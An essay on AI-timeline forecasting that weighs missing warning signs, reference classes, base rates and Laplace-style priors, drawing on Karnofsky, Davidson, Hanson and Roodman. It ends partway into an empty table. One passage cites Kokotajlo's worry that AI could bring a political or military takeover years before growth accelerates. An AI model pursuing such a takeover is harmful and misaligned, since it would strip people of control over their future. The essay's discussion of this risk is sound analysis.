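# Whether missing warning signs should lower the estimated chance of a coming technological transition

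## The question, and what must be fixed before it can be answered

A technological transition is a change in technology large enough to alter how most of the economy or society works. Industrialisation is the usual example, and the adoption of farming is an older one. Forecasters estimate the chance that another transition will come within a given period, most often one driven by artificial intelligence (AI). Much of their disagreement is about warning signs, which are observable events or trends that tend to come before a transition and are less common when none is coming. If the expected signs have not appeared, should the estimate fall, and by how much?

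In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the sceptic's economic argument. The argument is that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and if AI were about to multiply that rate, growth should already be speeding up, but in the richest countries it is stagnating. Karnofsky does not accept the conclusion, but he finds the argument reasonable, especially against forecasts of a transition by 2036 or sooner. A forum post from April 2025, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, gives a longer list of missing signs. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human.) The post said that AI had little or no effect on productivity, that stock prices did not reflect an expectation of AGI within five years, and that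 human translators still had work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, takes the other side in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argues that big technical developments often seem decades away until shortly before they arrive, even to the people who bring them about. Not knowing how to build something feels the same two years before success as fifty years before it. A reader commenting under the essay illustrates this with a twenty-sided die. Someone rolling until a 1 comes up should expect, before each roll, to need twenty more, even when the next roll will be a 1.

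Both sides can be right, since they have different signs and different periods in mind. Economic growth is a late sign, because world output responds only after a technology exists and firms have adopted it widely. Flat growth is therefore some evidence against a surge in the next few years, but hardly any against one in sixty years. Yudkowsky expects there to be evidence that AGI is coming but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because every sign short of AGI itself will be open to argument. He compares such evidence to smoke under a door. Smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but people who see it glance at one another and stay seated, whereas when an alarm rings they all know at once that leaving is acceptable. Someone who follows the research may therefore have reason to raise her estimate even while growth stays flat.

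An event isn't likely just because it can happen without warning. A 20-sided die gives no warning before it lands on 1, but the chance of at least one 1 in the next five rolls is about 23%, however long the player has been rolling.

### The basic terms in a small example

Suppose someone wants to know the chance that the bakery on her street will close within a year. She can start with the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out and ignoring the particulars of this one. The similar cases, perhaps a hundred small food shops in the same city, are the reference class. If ten of them close in a typical year, the base rate is 10% a year. She can use that as her prior, the probability she holds before she considers a given piece of evidence. The inside view starts from the particulars of the bakery, such as its rent, the baker's age and the supermarket that has just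 opened opposite.

Shorter opening hours would be a warning sign. Suppose half of the shops about to close cut their hours first, and a tenth of the other shops cut theirs too. The sign is then five times as probable in a shop that will close as in one that will stay open, which gives a likelihood ratio of five. Among the hundred shops, five of the ten that will close show the sign, and so do nine of the ninety that will stay open. A shop with shortened hours therefore has a 5 in 14 chance of closing, or about 36%, up from the prior of 10%. If the bakery has kept its usual hours, its estimated chance of closing falls by an amount that depends on the same two frequencies.

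Karnofsky uses the same reasoning to explain why some forecasts sound absurd at first. If a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, listeners may find no flaw in her plan and still doubt her, because they know there are many start-ups and almost none become Google. That base rate is their starting point, and the founder can try to overcome it by showing what makes her firm different.

The bakery has an advantage that technological transitions lack. Anyone can walk down the street and see whether it has closed.

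### What counts, by what date, and who decides

Small changes in wording can shift a forecast by decades. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues (2017). Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky takes the gap as a sign that the respondents had no real model of the future. A commenter suggests instead that the second group may have spaced out their answers to stay consistent, because they had first considered a series of increasingly difficult occupations. Under either explanation, a forecast that says only "human-level AI" could refer to either question,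 and the answers differ by 77 years.

A usable question needs an event, a date and someone to judge whether the event has happened. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* gives an exact date, but it also predicts that AGI will "still not be imminent" then, and no observation could settle whether something is imminent. The choice of judge can matter as much as the event. According to the blog post *Why there is no AGI*, the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI long gave OpenAI's board the sole right to declare that AGI had arrived, which would have ended Microsoft's rights to the technology. In April 2026, by the same account, the companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032, which is easier to agree on than whether AGI has arrived.

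The question must also be worded to exclude false positives. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which real world output exceeds 130% of its maximum over all previous years. Comparing output with its past maximum, rather than with the previous year, excludes recoveries from disasters. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 70 and a recovery brought it back to 95 the next year, growth in that year would be 36%, but output would still be below its earlier peak. A complete question might be whether world output, in the World Bank's figures, will exceed 130% of its previous maximum in any year up to 2050.

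### Three definitions of a transformative transition

Most writers on the subject want to forecast a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but some define it by a capability that the technology reaches, others by a rise in economic growth, and others by a change in the character of society.

One of the two definitions of transformative AI in Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is based on capability. A system would qualify if it could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or earned more than half of the world's wages. The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) sets a similar threshold, 50% of economically useful work, but requires AI to be replacing people in that work, not just able to. Replacement may come long after AI is able to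 do the work. The newsletter AI Snake Oil, which is critical of AI hype, points out that electricity and computing took decades to spread through the economy. Its article *AGI is not a milestone* therefore treats a definition such as "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" as a description of the state of the world, which no laboratory can test a system for. Laboratories can test systems on benchmarks, but developers can tune their systems to pass them without making anything useful. Simple practical criteria also have a long history. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recalls that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car.

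The growth definition comes from Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes her as counting AI as transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times faster, assuming people use it wherever it would be profitable. The factor of ten is modeled on the Industrial Revolution, during which world growth rose from roughly 0.1% to 1% a year. From today's level it means growth of 20–30% a year, the figure in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, and at that pace output doubles in less than four years. Because Cotra assumes full adoption, software could meet her definition before any statistics change, and someone would have to estimate what full adoption would have done. If that assumption is dropped, the forecaster can wait for the statistics but has to forecast adoption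 as well as invention.

Karnofsky's other 2016 definition was looser, covering AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He later wrote of a "new, qualitatively different future". In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) examined four such definitions, found all of them ambiguous, and tried to give the idea more structure. They argue that transformative changes are all practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo them even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. They sort these changes by breadth and severity. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare and little else, while electricity transformed most of life. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions visibly changed the long-run trends in measures of human welfare.

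Each definition gives a forecaster different things to watch, and each allows a different way for the transition to come without them.

| Definition | Signs to expect beforehand | How the signs could fail to appear |
|---|---|---|
| A capability reached | Better results on relevant tasks, longer jobs done without help, falling cost per task | The tests measure the wrong skills, or the leading project keeps its results to itself |
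| A tenfold rise in growth | Heavy investment, faster productivity growth, a smaller share of income going to labour | Adoption lags for years and the economic effects then arrive together |
| A qualitatively different society | Irreversible change in single fields, general dependence on the technology, shifts in political or military power | One advance produces radical change without the lesser changes coming first |

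The table includes the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, because *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models by Trammell and Korinek (2023), concludes that full automation of production would lower it and raise growth dramatically. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone themselves raise the possibility in the last row, and they call the question underexplored.

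### Objections to the growth and society definitions

The growth definition is the easiest to score, and it draws the most criticism. Kokotajlo objects to its timing. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks it could well come years before growth accelerates. New capabilities affect growth statistics only after companies have designed products, built factories and displaced incumbents, whereas a political or military takeover might need less time. He cites European expansion as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on the path it had followed since antiquity, and it accelerated only around 1850. He rightly warns against relying heavily on the analogy, since one historical case shows that this order of events is possible but is little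 evidence of how common it is.

Other critics object that a transition might never show up in growth rates. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* describes a world with very strong AI that does not make everybody rich, because governments keep it out of fields such as housing and medicine. A slow transition could also be missed. An economy that grows by only 1% a year more than quadruples in 150 years, and by then machines could have taken over most decisions without a single year of unusual growth. AI Snake Oil defends the measure, arguing that a marked change in the growth rate is a good proxy for whatever fundamental economic change a person cares about; the Industrial Revolution produced one and the internet barely did. That is a fair defence for a historian looking back over a century, but it helps much less in deciding when to start preparing.

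The society definition would cover all of these cases, but nobody can score it. The economist Bradford DeLong estimates that the world economy more than tripled between 1940 and 1965, a larger relative gain than in the eighty years of the Industrial Revolution. Reasonable people can disagree about whether those decades brought a comparable transition, and they could disagree just as easily in 2050 about whether the forecast of a "different future" had come true. Irreversibility is no easier to judge at the time, because it takes years of failed attempts, or of no attempts, to show that a change cannot be undone. Karnofsky acknowledged this difficulty in 2016 when he left the verdict to each person's judgment.

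Kokotajlo would rather work hard to sharpen a definition that captures what matters than adopt a precise one that does not. A forecaster can pursue both precision and relevance by asking separate questions about the 130% mark, a stated list of tasks and the verdict of a named panel of historians, and giving each its own probability. But she cannot take her probability from one definition and her missing signs from another. Flat growth is evidence against a growth surge by 2035, but it is much weaker evidence about whether some laboratory will have a system by then that could do most jobs.

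### Three kinds of absence

People who say there is "no sign" of a transition may mean that it has not happened yet, that someone looked for signs and found none, or that nobody has looked. A sign is missing in the proper sense only if someone has looked for it and not found it.

The fact that the bakery is still open today is part of its record, not a warning sign or the absence of one. Karnofsky occasionally hears a similar argument about transformative AI, that people have tried to build it for decades without success, so there is no reason to expect the future to differ. He answers that a few decades of failure are weak evidence when people have only been trying for a few decades. Deciding how much the record should count is part of setting the prior.

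Failing to find a warning sign is informative only if there was a place to look for it and a measure sensitive enough to detect it. Productivity statistics provide a place to look, but whether they are sensitive enough depends on how large the effect on productivity should be by now.

Missing warning signs may only mean that nobody has looked for them properly. In the discussion below the 2025 forum post, its author proposes a good test of progress, which is how much profit users of AI earn by replacing human labour. The author thinks improvement on this measure seems very slow, but adds that perhaps nobody has measured it accurately, and can point to few data beyond one study of customer-support workers. Yudkowsky gives a starker example. In 1942, when the first nuclear reactor was running in a squash court at the University of Chicago, people outside the project could truthfully have said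 that they saw no sign of nuclear power. This would have been no evidence of how near it was, because they could not see the reactor.

People can also see a sign without recognizing it. Yudkowsky observes that newspapers from the years before powered flight and nuclear energy reported events that now look like obvious precursors, but that readers at the time either missed their meaning or doubted it. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down, before she checks, which signs she expects and by when. Otherwise she will tend to decide afterwards whether what she saw was what she had expected.

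Confusing the three distorts the estimate. Someone who has already lowered her prior because seventy years of research have not produced AGI should not lower the estimate again because there is still no AGI. She may lower it for flat productivity figures, provided those figures would have moved by now if the transition were close. She should leave it unchanged for the profits that nobody has measured, and try to get them measured.

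## Choosing reference classes and finding base rates

The bakery's prior came from a hundred similar shops. Technological transitions have no such record, so a forecaster must first decide which past events are similar enough to count.

Even the bakery belongs to several classes, including small food shops, shops with an ageing owner and shops with a new supermarket opposite, and shops in each class may close at a different rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these classes the reference class problem. One of them, Hans Reichenbach, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But a narrower class has fewer members. If only three bakeries in the city ever faced a new supermarket, and two of them closed, the forecaster has learned very little. The problem is worse for a technological transition, because the class that fits best has no members and every wider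 class contains things that differ from the transition in ways that might matter.

### Several classes instead of one

One response is to use several imperfect classes instead of looking for the right one. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, does this for AGI. Davidson estimates a first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year of serious effort. He dates that effort from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. He lists classes that might bear on the project's difficulty, derives a rate or a limit from each, and weights the results by how relevant each class seems.

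He illustrates the method with invented numbers. Suppose 25% of hard problems in computer science are solved within 20 years. AGI is arguably such a problem, and a first-trial probability of 1/61 would give it the same 25% chance. (The yearly chance starts a little above the 20-year average because each year without success lowers it.) Suppose also that inventions which automate as much work as AGI would come less than once a century. The first-trial probability would then be below 1/100. Finally, suppose scientific fields quite often reach ambitious goals within a few decades, so that AGI should get at least a 5% chance in its first 50 years. That would put the first-trial probability above roughly 1/1000. Someone who considers the last two classes more relevant than the first would choose a value between 1/1000 and 1/100.

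For the real estimate Davidson uses four classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| High-impact technology that a field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly informative |
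| Development that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjecture | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the class of ambitious scientific goals, Davidson lists 11 successes from fields such as physics, medicine and transport. The median time to completion was 75 years. Taken at face value, that median would give AGI an even chance within 75 years of 1956 and a first-trial probability of about 1/76. His conservative estimate gives AGI a 25% chance in the first century and an even chance only after about 300 years. It is lower because a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, and because AGI may be harder than anything on the list. He still rates this class highest, since well-funded organisations are trying to build AGI and experts think it feasible in principle.

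The class of technologies under development in 2020 works as a check on the others. If the reasoning about AGI is sound, it should also work for other technologies that scientists are trying to build, without predicting a very large number of revolutions. Davidson assumes that ten potentially transformative projects were under way in 2020 and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to succeed within ten years. This gives his limit of 1/100, and an expectation of fewer than 0.25 gives 1/300. Both expectations are guesses, because the outcomes are still in the future. He considers the check highly relevant in principle but has very little confidence in the exact numbers.

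Davidson's figure of 1/130 a year for transformative developments rests on the assumptions that two such developments have occurred and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. If the two developments are farming and industrialisation, they occurred over about 12,000 years, an average of 1 in 6,000 a year. A modern year brings far more progress than an ancient one, so weighting by progress makes the present chance about 46 times higher. The 1/130 figure is an upper limit for AGI, because AGI is only one of the developments that could transform society. Davidson likes this reference class because it quantifies a common objection, that anything with such large effects must be unlikely. He trusts it only somewhat, since there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's.

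Mathematical conjectures are the reference class with the best data. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses a list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, with the dates they were proposed and resolved, updated in 2020. The analysis used a Kaplan-Meier estimator, which takes account of conjectures that are still open as well as those that have been resolved. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the data closely. On that curve, half of conjectures are still open after 117 years, and an open one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year, however old it is. The sample contains only conjectures that people remember, which may distort the rate. Davidson trusts the data more than the comparison, because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

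Using this rate to forecast also assumes that the conditions behind it will last, and they may be changing. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports that an AI model from Anthropic found a counterexample to a conjecture that had stood since 1939. One such result hardly changes an average over centuries, but if AI systems keep settling old conjectures, the past rate will be too low for the future.

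### Putting the rates together

Davidson did not find a precise formula useful for combining his classes. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best estimate of about 1/300. Once he allows for the failures since 1956, that range implies a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

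A formula would not have removed the need for judgment. Within the class of scientific goals alone, the estimates range from 1/3000 to 1/50. Their ordinary average is about 1/98, because the higher figure dominates it. Their geometric average, which treats a tenfold difference the same way at any scale, is about 1/390. Someone who weights the two figures equally still has to choose between these averages, and can't use the history of science to decide.

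Davidson's defence is that several weak arguments may together narrow the range of estimates even if no single class has both good data and a close resemblance to AGI. That is reasonable if the errors are independent, but here they are only partly independent because one person chose the classes, interpreted them and judged their relevance. The disagreement between classes can still help a forecaster decide how readily to revise her estimate. A long run of failures should barely change it if the classes all give similar rates, but should change it more if the rates differ by a factor of ten.

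In the discussion of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, one commenter calls the approach useless because research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. The reply is that Davidson relaxes this assumption in later versions of his model with little effect, and that the reference classes have the most influence on the result. That answers the complaint about trials, but it makes the choice of classes more important.

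### Transitions of the whole economy

Davidson's count of transformative developments leaves out how large each one was and how much growth came before it. The economist Robin Hanson tried to measure both in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He used 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. The early figures come from population estimates, on the assumption that most people lived close to subsistence. He described this history as a sequence of growth modes, meaning long periods in which the economy doubles at a steady pace.

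| Growth mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 (projected in 2000) | About 140 times |

Hanson calculates the speed-up for hunting by comparing its growth with that of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled every 34 million years, though he acknowledges that brain size is not economic output. His doubling time for industry is also shorter than any the world had seen. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and he attributed the difference to the transition from farming, which was still under way.

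Hanson's equation allows for such slow transitions. It combines the output of an old mode, x, and a new one, y, as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is 1, total output is the sum of the two. When a is very large, total output follows whichever mode is larger, so the change is abrupt. When a is close to zero, the change is very gradual. His best-fit value of a is 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. He suggests that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other.

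He calculates that if the next speed-up matches one of the earlier ones, the world economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The date is much less certain. If the industrial mode enlarges the economy by as much as hunting or farming did, the next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996. If it instead goes through as many doublings of its own while it is dominant as they did, the dates are 2067 and 2075.

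Hanson tested his equations by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The version in the table predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but it grew 37-fold. A rival version, which adds four modes together, predicted a 35-fold increase. The table's version got the new doubling time almost exactly right but put the transition to industry about 40 years too late, and Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing are less reliable than his estimates of speed. Estimating the chance of a transition by a given date requires the less reliable timing estimates. He also softened his wording between May 2000, when he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change would probably come within a century, and December, when he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode in that time. In a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he describes the data on the animal, forager and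 early farming eras as pretty poor.

The same history may contain no separate modes. Karnofsky points out in *A note on historical economic growth* that the faster growth since the Industrial Revolution could come from either a new mode or continuous acceleration. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) develops the second possibility. In his model, a larger economy grows faster because it can invest more in technology, and better technology makes everything else more productive.

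In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four inputs. The doubled labour, capital and skills would double output by themselves, and the doubled technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6. Output therefore grows ninefold in the second generation, from 4 to 36, after growing fourfold in the first.

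To compare the idea with history, Roodman used a simpler model with no separate inputs, in which growth depends only on the current level of output and on random shocks. He fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The fitted model reaches infinite output in finite time, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. That range assumes the model is right, and there are reasons to doubt it. When Roodman predicted each output figure by fitting the model only to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a break with the past, which fits Hanson's account. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

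Infinite output is impossible. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues used a similar curve, apparently as a joke, to predict an infinite human population on 13 November 2026. The growth rate of world population peaked in 1968 and has since halved. Roodman takes the infinity in 2047 as a sign that long-run growth is unstable, not as a forecast. He thinks output might surge, collapse, or do one after the other.

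The two models differ on whether history contains separate transitions to count. Hanson counts two economic transitions, or three if he includes the one from animal brains to hunting. On Roodman's curve, the farming and industrial revolutions are "gentle ripples" on one long climb, so a forecaster cannot use them to calculate how often transitions happen. Open Philanthropy makes a more modest argument that holds under either model. Growth has sped up greatly over history, and anyone who does not know why should give some probability to its speeding up again.

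### What a sample of two can support

If transitions arrive at random, at a steady rate per unit of technological progress, and two have arrived so far, the standard 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.24 to 7.2. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about an eighth of the observed rate to more than three and a half times it. Applying that range to Davidson's 1 in 130 a year gives an annual chance of between 1 in 1,070 and 1 in 36, or between 3% and 57% over thirty years.

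This range is wide, but it excludes a chance as high as 10% a year at the present pace of progress. If the chance were that high, by the same calculation we would expect about 26 transitions in history, but only two have happened. Those two also show that such events are possible, so the chance can't be zero.

Two cases are a poor guide to the size or timing of a third. If three values come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the middle one, so the third has only a one in three chance of falling between the first two. With three earlier values, the fourth has a one in two chance of falling within their range. Hanson called his estimate of a doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks "remarkably precise", but even if all his assumptions hold, the next value is as likely to fall outside that range as inside it. The failure of his 1976 and 1996 dates is also unremarkable,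 because a third value exceeds both of the first two one time in three.

These calculations also assume that the cases belong in the same reference class. Someone who thinks the shift from hunting to farming has little in common with the shift from farming to industry would put them in separate classes, with only one case in each.

### Does forecasting from reference classes work?

The case for reference classes comes mostly from psychology and planning. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people predict from the details of the case in front of them and neglect how similar cases turned out. Kahneman's best-known example is a school curriculum he worked on in Israel, which his team expected to finish in about two years but took eight. After they made that estimate, one member, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never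 finished and that the others had taken at least seven years.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, found the same optimism when he and his colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Rail projects cost on average about 45% more than planned, and roads about 20% more. A planner who knows this can add the usual overrun to her own estimate. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran forecasting tournaments on world politics, advises forecasters to start from the outside view and then adjust cautiously for the particulars of the case. In his tournaments, a training course of about an hour that taught people to look for comparison classes improved accuracy by roughly 10%. The course also taught other techniques, so the improvement can't be attributed to comparison classes alone.

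All of this evidence comes from questions whose outcomes forecasters soon learn, and most of it comes from classes with many members, such as the hundreds of finished railways. Most of Tetlock's questions closed within about a year, and his earlier work found that experts forecasting about five years ahead did little better than chance. No one has a comparable record for forecasts of unique events decades away.

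Yudkowsky doubts that the results carry over. He argues that the experiments favouring the outside view had people draw one more sample "from the same bag", as when someone predicts how late her Christmas presents will be this year from how late they were in other years. He proposes that if the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is making an analogy and should not cite the track record of reference-class forecasting as support. By this rule mathematical conjectures are only an analogy for AGI, and Davidson's low rating of them seems right. One reader replied that the difference is a matter of degree, since even the assumption that this Christmas will resemble the last ten is a judgment. That is true, but the degree matters a great deal, because a planner can check whether a new railway overran like earlier ones, while nobody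 will be able to check whether 1/300 was the right first-trial probability for AGI.

The evidence may still help indirectly, by giving people a reason to distrust their own detailed arguments. Another participant in the same debate recalled often hearing, a few years earlier, that AI had just reached the intelligence of an insect. Computers had also just reached the computing power of an insect's brain, the argument went, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power, perhaps quite soon. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had already thought around 1990 that machines had recently reached insect level, and in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom dated the same achievement to the 1970s. This small class of past claims can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, but it is a good reason to put less weight on the newest version of the argument.

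### How reference classes fail

Forecasters who are free to choose the reference class can pick one that gives the answer they want. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" as an alternative class, which includes immortality, teleportation, mind control and cheap gold from lead. A sceptic who puts AGI in this class will find hardly any successes, while an enthusiast who compares it with the great achievements of physics and chemistry will find almost nothing but successes. The reviewers' list also includes flying to the moon, an ancient fantasy that engineers eventually took on as a project and achieved. Someone in 1950 forecasting a moon landing could have made a case for either class.

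Tetlock's forecasters were also free to choose their reference classes, and they still did well. But they answered many questions and saw their scores, which would have exposed anyone who kept choosing convenient classes. A forecaster of a single distant event gets no such feedback. She can at least write down her classes before she works out their rates, and publish the rates from the classes she rejected.

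The bias from listing only successes is easy to quantify. Six of Davidson's 11 successes had arrived by the median of 75 years. Suppose that for each success, two comparable efforts had still not succeeded after a century. Adding them would bring the list to 33, and the share that succeeded within 75 years would fall from about half to 18%. The first-trial probability would fall from 1/76 to about 1/340, close to Davidson's conservative 1/300. His correction for the missing failures is therefore roughly the same as assuming two for every success. This may be about right, but only a list of the failures could confirm it. The researchers at AI Impacts could do better with conjectures because unsolved ones have names and dates, which abandoned research programmes often lack.

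Other classes are too vague for anyone to count their members. Davidson admits that "ambitious", "serious" and "high impact" have no sharp boundaries. The number of past transitions is also uncertain. Hanson's version with four added modes fits the data nearly as well as the one in his table. It contains an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, that became dominant in 1730 and gave way to industry in 1903. Hanson found this mode hard to interpret and suspected that it only helped the equation describe a slow change. If this mode is real, there have been three economic transitions instead of two, which raises the base rate by half. Historians who count the boom of 1940 to 1965 as a transition would raise it again.

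### The quarrel over the term "outside view"

Kokotajlo, who criticizes using growth to measure AI's arrival, thinks people should stop using the term "outside view". It originally meant forecasting from a reference class. He noticed people, including himself, using it for extending trends, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. He roughly estimates that only a fifth of uses involve a reference class. He argues that research on reference classes has given the term a good reputation, and that people who merely find a claim strange use the term to make their intuition seem more credible.

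Someone once told Kokotajlo that because nobody has ever seen AGI take off, any attempt to understand it must use the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since reference classes work best when there are many past cases. One reader defended the remark, arguing that without past cases people also lack a good causal model. Kokotajlo answered that engineers landed people on the moon using a model of how rockets work, without a reference class of previous landings. His example shows that a good causal model can succeed without precedents, but the example is less helpful for AGI, where people disagree about the model.

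Several readers wanted to keep the term "outside view". One argued that most of the practices on Kokotajlo's list are alike in relying on patterns in past cases rather than a model of causes. He thought intellectuals generally use such methods too little, and that people should directly criticize anyone who gives them too much weight. He preferred "an outside view" to "the outside view" because there is usually more than one. Another reader had found that conversations tended to go worse when someone invoked the ban on the term, though Kokotajlo replied that others had found it helpful. Yudkowsky expected the ban to fail because people would call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting" instead.

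Kokotajlo makes the most practical point in the exchange when he answers Yudkowsky that anyone who claims to have a reference class can be asked which class it is and why it is the best one to use. Davidson can answer both questions for each of his four classes, though his answers are open to dispute. Someone who says only that AGI seems unlikely "on the outside view" may have no class in mind.

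## Turning a base rate and past failure into a probability

A first-trial probability of 1/300 describes the prospects of AGI in 1956, before anyone had failed to build it. A forecaster today has to account for the failures since then and convert the yearly probability into a probability over a longer period. The oldest method for doing this uses no base rate. It gives poor answers for AGI, but the better method is a modified version of it.

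### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the N days so far. Three sunrises in three days would hardly justify certainty about a fourth, so he did not use the observed frequency of 100% as the probability. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Under these assumptions, the probability of another sunrise is (N + 1)/(N + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession.

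Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives the rule from billiard balls, and the same derivation works for AGI. One ball is rolled and stops at a random point on the table. The share of the table to its left represents the unknown yearly chance of building AGI. Another ball is then rolled for each year of research, and it counts as a success if it stops to the left of the first. After 64 failures, there are 65 balls on the table, and the first is furthest left. The balls leave 66 gaps, including the two at the ends, and the next ball is equally likely to stop in any of them. Only one gap is to the left of the first ball, so the chance of success next year is 1/66.

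We can also use the balls to calculate the chance of success over a longer period. The first ball has a 1/65 chance of being the leftmost of 65 and a 1/81 chance of being the leftmost of 81. After 64 years without success, the chance that the next 16 will also pass without success is therefore 65/81, or about 80%. Davidson made this calculation for AGI, counting 64 years without success from the Dartmouth conference to 2020, and got a 20% chance of success by the end of 2036.

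### Why the rule is too optimistic

Before any trials, the same reasoning gives a 50% chance of success on the first one. By this rule, the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance (10/11) within ten. Hardly any ambitious research project succeeds that fast, and people knew this at the time. Because the rule's initial estimate is too high, its estimate after 64 failures is still too high.

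The problem with Laplace's rule is its assumption that all values of the unknown chance are equally likely. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that this makes a chance between 0 and 0.0001 no more plausible than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. But many processes rarely succeed, so very small chances deserve more weight.

The early forecasts also depend on the unit of time. With two-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first decade falls from 91% to 83%, and with monthly trials it rises to 99%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, remove this dependence. If there has been no success in n years, their version puts the chance of one in the next m years at m/(m + n), whatever the unit. For AGI in 2020 this is 16/80, again 20%. But when n is zero the formula gives certainty, so the earliest forecasts are still too optimistic.

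People use the same reasoning informally when they say that something that has lasted ten years will probably last about another ten. Davidson gives the example of a new building that has stood for a month. Nobody would expect it to stand for only one more month, because we know, independently of this one's age, that most buildings last for decades.

### A rule with a lower starting point

Davidson's repair is to let the forecaster choose the starting point. Laplace's rule behaves as if she had already seen one success and one failure before the first trial. Suppose instead that she starts with v imaginary successes and enough imaginary failures to make successes one in g of the total, which is vg observations in all. Her first-trial probability is then 1/g. After n real failures, she has v successes in vg + n observations, so the chance for the next trial is

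1/(g + n/v).

The number v is the parameter called virtual successes. With g = 2 and v = 1, the formula is Laplace's rule.

To get the chance over several trials, she multiplies the chances of failure. If v is 1, the next trial fails with probability (g + n − 1)/(g + n), the one after it with probability (g + n)/(g + n + 1), and so on. Each denominator cancels the next numerator. What remains, after m trials, is (g + n − 1)/(g + n + m − 1), and the chance of at least one success is

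m/(g + n + m − 1).

For the best estimate of 1/300, with 64 failures and 16 years to go, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%. When the first-trial probability is 1/g, the chance of success within the first g − 1 trials is always one half, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 means an even chance within about 300 years.

The table below applies the formula to the best estimate, to both ends of the preferred range, and to Laplace's 1/2. The last column shows the results if 2026 also ends without AGI, which would make 70 failures with ten years left.

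| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 failures in a row | Yearly chance after them | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
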